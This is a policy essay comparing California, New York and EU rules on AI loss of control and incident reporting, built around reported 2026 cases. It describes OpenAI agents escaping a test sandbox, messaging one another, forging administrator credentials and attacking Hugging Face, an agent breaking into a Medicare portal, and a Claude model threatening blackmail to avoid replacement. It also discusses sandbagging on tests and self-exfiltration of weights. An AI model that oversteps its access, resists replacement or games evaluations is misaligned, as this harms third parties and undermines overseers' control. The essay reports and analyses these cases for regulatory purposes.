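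But California and the EU can't bind every developer. If the most likely alternative publisher is a foreign company that ignores their rules, the argument regains much of its force. The EU can fine a company that does business there, but it has much less influence over one that doesn't, even though people in Europe can still get its weights.

A marginal-risk test can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If each new open model gives criminals 5% more help than the last, no single release adds much, but after ten releases they have 63% more help than at the start. A test that compares each model with the latest one already available would allow every release. A fixed limit on what a model can do would eventually stop these releases, and the Code's acceptance test allows a provider to set one.

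The same problem affects the Code's security exemption. If open models are about four months behind, a hosted model that leads the field today could soon be weaker than a downloadable one, and the hosted model's provider would no longer have to protect it from theft. That is reasonable if the downloadable model offers everything a thief would want. But if the company that published it justified the release by marginal risk, nobody may ever have decided whether that level of capability was safe to make permanently available.

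The two arguments conflict most over models that only match what people can already download. The marginal-risk argument is usually better for these models, because even a complete ban would leave the existing copies in circulation. It gives much less support to publishing the most capable open model yet. Even if a similar hosted model exists, its provider can monitor users, repair safeguards and withdraw it, so an unrecallable copy could still add more than a little risk. A rule based on recallability would focus on these leading releases. SB 53 does not single them out, and the AI Act's compute threshold also covers many models that are much less capable.

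## Loss of control in SB 53 and the EU Code

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of the copies. A developer can also lose control of a model it has never released if the model works around its restrictions and nobody stops it.

This possibility weakens the main argument for waiting until after release to address problems with hosted models. In the earlier example, releasing a recallable model immediately was worth 17, and waiting to learn more was worth 9. If a dangerous model could prevent the developer from withdrawing it, immediate release would be worth only 8, the same as publishing the weights, so waiting would be better.

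Shutdown can fail in several ways. The model might have copied its weights to computers that the developer doesn't control, or gained enough access to the developer's own systems to restart itself. The developer might also not know that anything is wrong, and so not use an off switch that works.

### The provisions side by side

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Behaviour no user asked for, "escape" of weights, or a critical failure of controls | "Evading the control" of the developer or user; "loss of control", undefined | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
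| Must the developer assess it before release? | Yes, if it could lead to critical harm | Large developers, as their own frameworks provide | Yes, always |
| Must the developer report it if nobody is hurt? | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Only some deception of the developer | Yes, if there is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| What about models used only inside the company? | The release duties apply to uses beyond training and evaluation | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Brief evaluations during development |

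In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Because this includes users, a bank's AI agent that ignored the bank's instruction to stop would have evaded control even if the developer could still cut off access. The developer of a downloaded model no longer controls it, so the model could evade only its user's control. But evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the resulting harm could exceed the act's thresholds for casualties or property damage.

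The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes loss of control one of the four risks that every signatory must assess before release. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that humans can't reliably direct could qualify even if they can still shut it down. The definition doesn't require deaths or damage, and providers must assess the risk even if they consider it unlikely.

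The Code also lists features of a model that might contribute to the risk. Some are capabilities, such as acting autonomously, planning far ahead, copying itself, evading human oversight and recognising when someone is testing it. Others are propensities, meaning tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals, "colluding" with other models and acting without regard for the law. A developer can test whether a model is able to evade oversight by asking it to try, but testing whether it tends to do so requires watching how it behaves when nobody has asked.

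California's SB 1047 approached the problem through incident reports. Its enrolled text defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways: a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request; the escape, theft or accidental release of its weights, or unauthorised access to them; the failure of important technical or administrative controls; or unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm. The first three required no harm. A developer would still have had to decide whether an event had "demonstrably" raised the risk, which leaves much room for argument when a model has only behaved oddly.

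### Which incidents SB 53 makes reportable

SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

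Only the deception provision can apply before anyone suffers harm. Its exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers run tests designed to elicit deception and would have less reason to run them if they had to report each deception to the state. The exception doesn't cover other tests, so the provision could still apply if a model deliberately performed badly on an ordinary biology test to make its developer think it harmless.

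The other provisions leave out the most obvious examples of an unrecallable model. If a model copied its weights to a server in another country, where its developer couldn't reach them, SB 53 wouldn't require a report until someone was hurt, unless the model had deceived the developer in the process. If a developer lost control of a model for a minute, causing a warehouse robot to break someone's wrist, the developer would have to report it even if it had already fixed the problem.

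The legislature narrowed these provisions in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of changes made "to address opposition concerns" includes limiting certain incident types to those that "actually result in harm". These were probably the provisions on model weights and loss of control, which now require death or bodily injury. The committee gave no separate reason for this change.

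There is a reasonable case for requiring harm, because the act doesn't define loss of control and without some limit a developer might have to report every coding agent that deleted the wrong file. But legislators could have limited the provision as they did the one on deception, by requiring evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the injury condition, a developer that loses control of its model doesn't have to report it under this provision unless the model has hurt someone. That fits badly with the committee's explanation of the reporting system, which is supposed to identify potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes.

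### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also lets the state learn about models that nobody outside the company can use, by requiring a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. In its safety framework, the developer must describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

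The committee thought this was particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release. But the September amendments also removed the requirement that companies publish their internal-use assessments. The state now keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Business groups still objected, telling the committee that reports every three months were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. Theft is a fair worry when reports describe weaknesses in detail, but a summary need not include many such descriptions.

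The duty to summarise assessments covers only what the company chose to assess, so a developer that hadn't considered whether its agents might secretly cooperate would have nothing to summarise on that subject. Three months is also a long time in model development. In the case below, 60 days passed between the first message an agent left for others without permission and the start of the break-in at another company.

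### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were running as agents, able to carry out long series of actions by themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what should have been a closed environment, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

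The problem had begun during training. In May and June, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

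The agents then looked for help with their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

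Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have therefore checked the days of the attack more closely than the weeks of missed warnings before it or the shutdown afterwards. OpenAI is the main source for both of those periods.

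### How SB 53 applies to the break-in

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. On the known facts, he was clearly right about three of the four incident types.

The provision on weights requires an injury, and no reports mention one. The provision on catastrophic risk requires the risk to materialise, and the theft of a few credentials and repositories is far below the act's thresholds. The provision on loss of control comes closer to applying, because for several days the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for or would have allowed. But it also requires death or bodily injury, so even a $900 million loss to Hugging Face would not by itself trigger it.

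The deception provision is harder to dismiss. SB 53 defines a frontier model by how much computing power went into its training, so the research model can qualify even though it was never for sale. It was probably large enough, since OpenAI calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents certainly subverted OpenAI's controls. They did so during an evaluation, but the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because this one was designed to measure whether they could exploit flaws in the software OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI says it didn't intend them to attack its own infrastructure. The exception is even less relevant to the activity in May, which took place in training.

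The first of two remaining doubts is whether the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Some of them used forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents fooled a computer and that none of them lied to its staff. This distinction is weak, since a developer mostly controls and monitors its models through computers, but a court might accept it because the act doesn't define deception.

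The other question is whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. In its technical report, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and warns that criminals will use such groups deliberately. This suggests the risk was higher than most people had thought. But a developer could argue that agents searching for test answers are a long way from causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

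The state could reasonably have decided this either way. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so his statement may not be final. LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, says it "seems far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting in California, New York or Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's rules.

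SB 1047's wording would have fitted the facts better. The agents had acted autonomously, in ways no user requested, and important technical controls had failed. The state would have had to show a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, but it would not have had to show deception. The duty to report might also have arisen earlier, in late May or June, when staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. An early report could have prompted awkward questions before the tests resumed on 7 July. But reporting would still have depended on someone at OpenAI recognising what the warnings meant, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

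### How the Code applies to the break-in

OpenAI has signed the Code, under which signatories are expected to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code sorts these incidents by consequence and sets a different deadline for each category.

Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is the least plausible category, because Hugging Face hosts models and datasets and could replace the stolen credentials. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health. The agents copied some private data, which might have infringed European privacy law if the data concerned identifiable people, but OpenAI describes the data that GPT-5.6 Sol made public as evaluation data.

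The best match is "a serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks and the self-exfiltration of model weights (a model copying its own weights out of secure storage). The category has no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage. An attack that took over part of another company's production systems seems serious on any ordinary reading.

The break-in could be reportable under the Code because of GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the Code didn't apply to the research model that carried out most of it. OpenAI might object that the Code is for providers of models on the EU market, and the research model wasn't on any market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, presumably in Europe too. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI might also object that it was testing a version of GPT-5.6 Sol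 with reduced safeguards, but the Code generally treats such versions as part of the same model when a provider assesses and reduces the model's risks.

The other objection is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A provider could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also causes one of the harms in the Act, such as serious damage to property. The better reading is that the signatories promised something more specific, because otherwise the Code's separate category for breaches would have little purpose. This reading also fits the Code's instruction to interpret commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

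If the break-in somehow didn't qualify, it would be hard to deny that it was a "near miss", the Code's term for when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A provider doesn't have to report a near miss separately, but it must reconsider its framework if the near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, and update the Model Report if the near miss seriously undermines the reasons given there for accepting those risks.

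OpenAI's August account doesn't mention a report to the AI Office or any other regulator, but the company may still have made one, since such reports can be confidential. Even without a report, the AI Office could have learned of the incident from OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July.

The Code has its own weakness with research models. A signatory must fully assess a model's risks, including loss of control, before putting it on the market. During development, it needs to run only the briefer evaluations at set points, unless those reveal a reason to do more. A model that stays in the laboratory might never get the full assessment, although it could be more capable and have fewer safeguards than anything the company sells. SB 53 is clearer here because its duties on internal use don't depend on any plan to release the model.

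### The charge of speculation

Critics of these provisions could fairly say in 2025 that lawmakers were regulating something that had happened only in experiments, while deepfakes and privacy violations were already hurting people. The committee's evidence for SB 53 included a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points, a version of GPT-4 that pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human to solve a puzzle for it, and a Claude model that threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid replacement. In the last case, researchers had given the model both the information about the affair and a reason to use it. The committee acknowledged that the behaviour came from research settings, that experts disagreed considerably about the danger, and that this was among the "more speculative risks".

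The committee answered that legislatures face an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts on limited evidence may require precautions that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late for precautions to work. The dilemma again concerns the value of waiting, but here waiting is risky because the legislature might lose the chance to act.

The July incident is a much stronger reply because nobody had staged it to test whether the agents would misbehave, and a real company had to deal with the consequences. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so the problem wasn't limited to one developer. Before it knew whose agents were responsible, Hugging Face had written that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been predicting.

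In September, three state lawmakers, including Wiener and Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", according to KTVU. Their view is unsurprising, but OpenAI used the same phrase and said its models now presented "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI's admission is more persuasive because it invites regulation, although the company also has some commercial interest in describing its models as powerful.

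The objection that loss of control is speculative is a good reason for caution about banning a model or requiring an expensive safeguard, but a poor reason to require an injury before a developer has to file a report. If the evidence is thin, reports of harmless incidents can improve it with little effort, and if the risk is imaginary, developers will have few to file. LawAI similarly argues that observing real incidents can help resolve disagreements about both the facts and the policy.

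### What can be inferred about catastrophe

The incident is much weaker evidence that a model will cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of aiming to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while working out what it could do. That isn't entirely reassuring, since agents with a harmless goal still attacked another company to achieve it.

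They were also poorly organised. Some interfered with each other's work, and others declined to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. Of the test problems they discussed, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model, which may have encouraged them to try increasingly extreme methods. Models with ordinary, solvable tasks might use such methods much less often.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and they may do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. Developers will also keep testing models with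 fewer safeguards, because they need to know what the models can do.

Most importantly for loss of control, OpenAI could still stop its agents, even though it could no longer direct them reliably. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It then moved the weights to restricted storage. Its August account doesn't describe any model copying its weights elsewhere or resisting the shutdown.

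OpenAI took too long to connect the agents to the attack. They regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't make the connection until 20 July, four days after the victim had announced the attack. In those 12 days, the agents took some credentials, code and data from a company that could recover from the loss. A model with the same 12 days to attack a laboratory or a power company could do far more damage, but one case of agents searching for test answers is little evidence of how likely a model is to attack such a target.

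## Incident reporting deadlines as a means of correction

Developers usually learn of an incident before regulators, who can't respond until they know about it. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules therefore set deadlines for developers to report incidents to the authorities, as SB 1047 would have done. Only the EU deadlines depend on whether the damage is irreversible, and this affects how fast a provider must report but not whether it may release a model.

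### The deadlines and what starts them

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) sets incident reporting deadlines. The EU has one set of deadlines in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and another in *Article 73* of the AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk systems.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
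| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An AI safety incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that one has occurred |
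| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
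| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Learning of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days | Learning of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Learning of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |

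A widespread infringement is, roughly, an unlawful act that harms people in several member states.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York kept its 72-hour deadline in the final law. The 72 hours run from the "determination" that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the original bill, a reasonable belief was enough to start the 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also says that New York, like California, has a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

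When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer notices suspicious activity on 1 March and takes three weeks to conclude that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's 72-hour deadline would end on 25 March. California's 15-day deadline would end on 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it noticed the activity, or on 6 April if it did so when it finished investigating. SB 53 doesn't specify which. SB 1047 would have left less room for delay because a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred could start its deadline, and suspicious activity can support such a belief long before an investigation ends.

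The Code deals with part of this problem by requiring a provider to report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, without waiting for proof. But the Code also excuses late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

### Article 73, Article 55 and the Omnibus

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to meet its deadlines, but a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to decide for itself what "undue delay" means.

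Both articles depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), reproduced in European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
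- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Each of these is a harm that has already happened. Theft of model weights isn't on the list, so a company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that it needn't report a theft until someone used the weights to cause harm. The AI Office might reply that losing such a valuable file is itself serious harm to property. Signatories would find it harder to argue that they needn't report a theft, because the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately.

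The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 doesn't seem to have postponed Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delayed duties as those in Chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But this duty may have little practical effect for now, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III. If those rules don't apply until December 2027, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on.

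The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now exclusively supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it receives those providers' serious incident reports. If OpenAI sold a high-risk hiring tool based on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. A startup that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would normally report to the national authority where the incident occurred.

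Providers have had to prepare for Article 73 without final guidance. The European Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025 but did not begin consulting on a draft until 26 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* indicates that the final version was still unpublished in late May 2026. The Commission published a separate template for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, three months after the duty to report them began.

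### Irreversible disruption and the two-day report

The EU's two-day reporting deadline is the clearest legal consequence of irreversibility in any of these texts. It applies only after the disruption has happened, so it can't delay a release.

The Code's other deadlines don't track how permanent the harm is. A provider has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cybersecurity breach, which engineers might repair in an afternoon. The deadlines may instead reflect how much the authorities can still do. If a cyberattack destroys a city's pumping equipment, officials have to arrange drinking water immediately, whereas an investigation into one death can often begin a week later.

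But that explanation doesn't fit the word "irreversible" very well, because a hospital without electricity needs help just as quickly whether engineers can repair the substation or have to replace it.

Providers may also find it hard to tell in time whether a disruption is irreversible. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a power station, and engineers need two weeks to find out whether the turbine is beyond repair. The Code lets a provider act on a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption, but doesn't extend this to a suspicion that the disruption is irreversible. A provider that assumed the turbine could be repaired might conclude that it had five days to report if the shutdown was a cyberattack, or 15 days if it caused serious harm to property. If neither applied, the provider might not report at all.

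A provider unsure whether a disruption is permanent has little reason to take the longer deadline. Under the Code's recitals, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and providers can note in it what they don't yet know. A better rule would set a two-day deadline for any serious disruption of critical infrastructure and leave the question of permanence to a later report.

### What happens after a report

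In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office must review it and may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But SB 53 gives the office no power to halt a model or order a developer to change anything. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can seek the act's usual civil penalty.

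California exempts these reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the names removed. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that the first summary may be nearly empty. If it covers only one or two incidents, the office will struggle to say anything useful without revealing which company was involved.

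The office may eventually receive fewer reports. SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to inform California. The state would then depend on federal officials to pass on the information.

Under New York's law, developers will report to the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the law defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, so New York's shorter deadline won't by itself make many more incidents reportable.

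The Code requires much more information than SB 53. The initial report must describe the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the causes and of any related patterns, such as a series of near misses.

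Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved even if the victim is dead or the stolen weights are still online.

These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Commission can use them to decide whether to request a withdrawal or recall, but the Code sets no deadline for that decision. Article 73, by contrast, requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk system. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause of the incident. Neither the Code nor Article 73 requires anyone to publish the reports.

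### A timeline for stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a hosted frontier model on day 0. The developer discovers the theft on day 3, and the thief posts the weights online on day 4.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the weights |
| 3 | The developer discovers the theft |
| 4 | The thief posts the weights online |
| 6 | SB 1047's deadline, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
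| 8 | The Code's deadline for an initial report |
| 36 | The Code's deadline for the first update, if the initial report arrived on day 8 and the incident is unresolved |
| No date | SB 53's deadline, unless the theft results in death or bodily injury |

SB 53 doesn't require a report on day 3, day 4 or day 36, because a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The law's 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents. If someone used the stolen weights to poison a person on day 200, and the developer discovered the connection on day 210, the report would be due on day 225. California could therefore learn of the theft 217 days after the Code's deadline. If more people were in imminent danger, the developer would have to alert an appropriate authority by day 211.

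New York's final law also requires a report only after someone has died or been injured, if Wikipedia's summary is accurate. The original bill was closer to SB 1047 and listed unauthorised access to a model's weights as an example of a reportable incident, even if nobody had been hurt.

California's legislators used broader wording in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, where a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in damage to, or loss of, property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

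The Code handles this case better, but the report it requires can still arrive four days after the weights go online. Even a 24-hour deadline would let the developer wait until day 4. By then the authorities can ask websites to remove the file and warn other developers about the thief's methods, but they can't retrieve every copy. The developer's best chance to prevent publication was to protect the weights before day 0, and its next best was to act on day 3 without waiting for a regulator.

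### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it made the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

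OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it until the next afternoon. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

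Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company should have been much faster.

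If OpenAI first learned of the incident on 12 August, the regimes would have applied as follows:

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody was hurt, and the agent isn't known to have deceived OpenAI | None |
| SB 1047, had it become law | Only if the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 15 August |
| RAISE Act | No. It wasn't in force, and its incident types closely match SB 53's | None |
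| EU Code | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. A research agent isn't a high-risk system merely because it attacks a health portal | None |

The Code fits best, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. Services Australia rated the impact as "low", and the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so it may not have been a version of any model on the EU market. Still, an AI agent ran its own instructions on a government server, which seems serious even if it found little of value there. The Code's list of incidents also isn't limited to those in Europe.

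None of these regimes would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and Services Australia would have learned of the flaw in its server only if the office passed on the warning. The victim of a security flaw is often the one who most needs to know about it, because only the victim can fix it. A duty to notify the victim directly would have been more useful in this case than any of the deadlines in the table.

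A deadline could also have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had told Services Australia by 17 August and the agency had again taken five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline on about 22 August, 24 days sooner, but the flaw would still have been open for more than two months. Every fixed deadline in these laws starts when the company learns something, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done.

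According to the Code's recitals, companies may lose or overwrite the relevant information before they know they need it, so the Code requires processes for tracking and documenting it in advance. A company that has to search 50 petabytes of old data, as Lehane said OpenAI did, will often find incidents months late, however short the reporting deadline.

### Incidents that fit no category

In another 2026 incident, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) observes that this doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm. The posts may have hurt nobody, but they showed the agents were acting outside the company without permission. A regulator would want to know that before the same behaviour reached a more important website.

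On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for publishing such cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. OpenAI set no target for complex cases, including those in which it might have to notify outsiders. The Medicare break-in would probably have been one of these, so the new targets might not have made OpenAI disclose it any sooner.

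The system produced information that no law had required OpenAI to publish. One of its first six reports describes an October 2025 test in which a model couldn't find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that file. But OpenAI published the report about 11 months later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also disclosed incidents months late.

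### Whether reports come too late

Incident reports describe harm after it has happened. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, even a perfect report two days later can't undo the release, though it may help doctors respond. Reporting is therefore a poor substitute for safeguards that could prevent the first irreversible event.

The case for reporting is stronger when a similar incident could happen again. Suppose ten developers use the same flawed testing software, and each has a 0.2% chance per day that its agents will escape. After the first escape, the chance that agents will escape from at least one of the other nine developers is about 9% over five days and 24% over 15 days. If a warning reached those developers at the deadline and they fixed the flaw immediately, a five-day deadline would prevent much more harm than a 15-day one. Some of that harm might be irreversible, even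 if the first escape did no lasting damage.

The Medicare break-in happened 22 days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it the same day and reported it five days later, regulators would have had 17 days to ask why its agents could attack outside systems. That might not have prevented the second attack, since OpenAI continued testing despite internal warnings. But a company can dismiss its own staff's concerns more easily than questions from a regulator that can fine it.

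Lehane said fast reporting is difficult in practice because some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know immediately. The Code requires a basic report first and the analysis later, and Article 73 similarly allows an incomplete first report. This approach seems right, because a server's owner can disconnect it without knowing why an agent attacked it. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require a follow-up, so California gets neither the speed of the Code's shorter deadlines nor the detail of its final reports.

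To prevent a second event, the warning from a fast report must also reach the people who could cause or suffer it. SB 53 lists the public bodies that may receive a report from the Office of Emergency Services, but the list doesn't include other developers. Those developers may have to wait up to a year for an anonymized, aggregated summary. Under the Code, providers must consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify a model's risks, which gives the office a way to warn them. But the Code neither requires the office to send a warning nor sets a deadline for one.

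## What the drafting records say about irreversibility

The two-day reporting rule shows that EU lawmakers thought about irreversible damage at least once. Concern about such damage may also have influenced rules that never mention it, and the best evidence of this is what lawmakers and their staff wrote while drafting. In California, legislative staff analyse a bill before a committee hears it, and a governor who vetoes a bill explains why. In the EU, a law's recitals give reasons for its articles.

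Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. The strongest is a lawmaker giving permanence as a reason for a rule. A rule that depends on permanence without anyone explaining why is weaker evidence. A rule that only produces the result a concern with permanence would produce proves very little.

### Why a matching threshold proves little

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is consistent with a concern about irreversibility but isn't evidence of it. A legislator who cared only about the size of a harm would count deaths because they are a large loss, and one who cared only about permanence would count them because they can't be reversed. Both would also need a number to keep ordinary accidents out of the law. If each had an 80% chance of writing a threshold like this one, finding it in the act wouldn't make either motive more likely.

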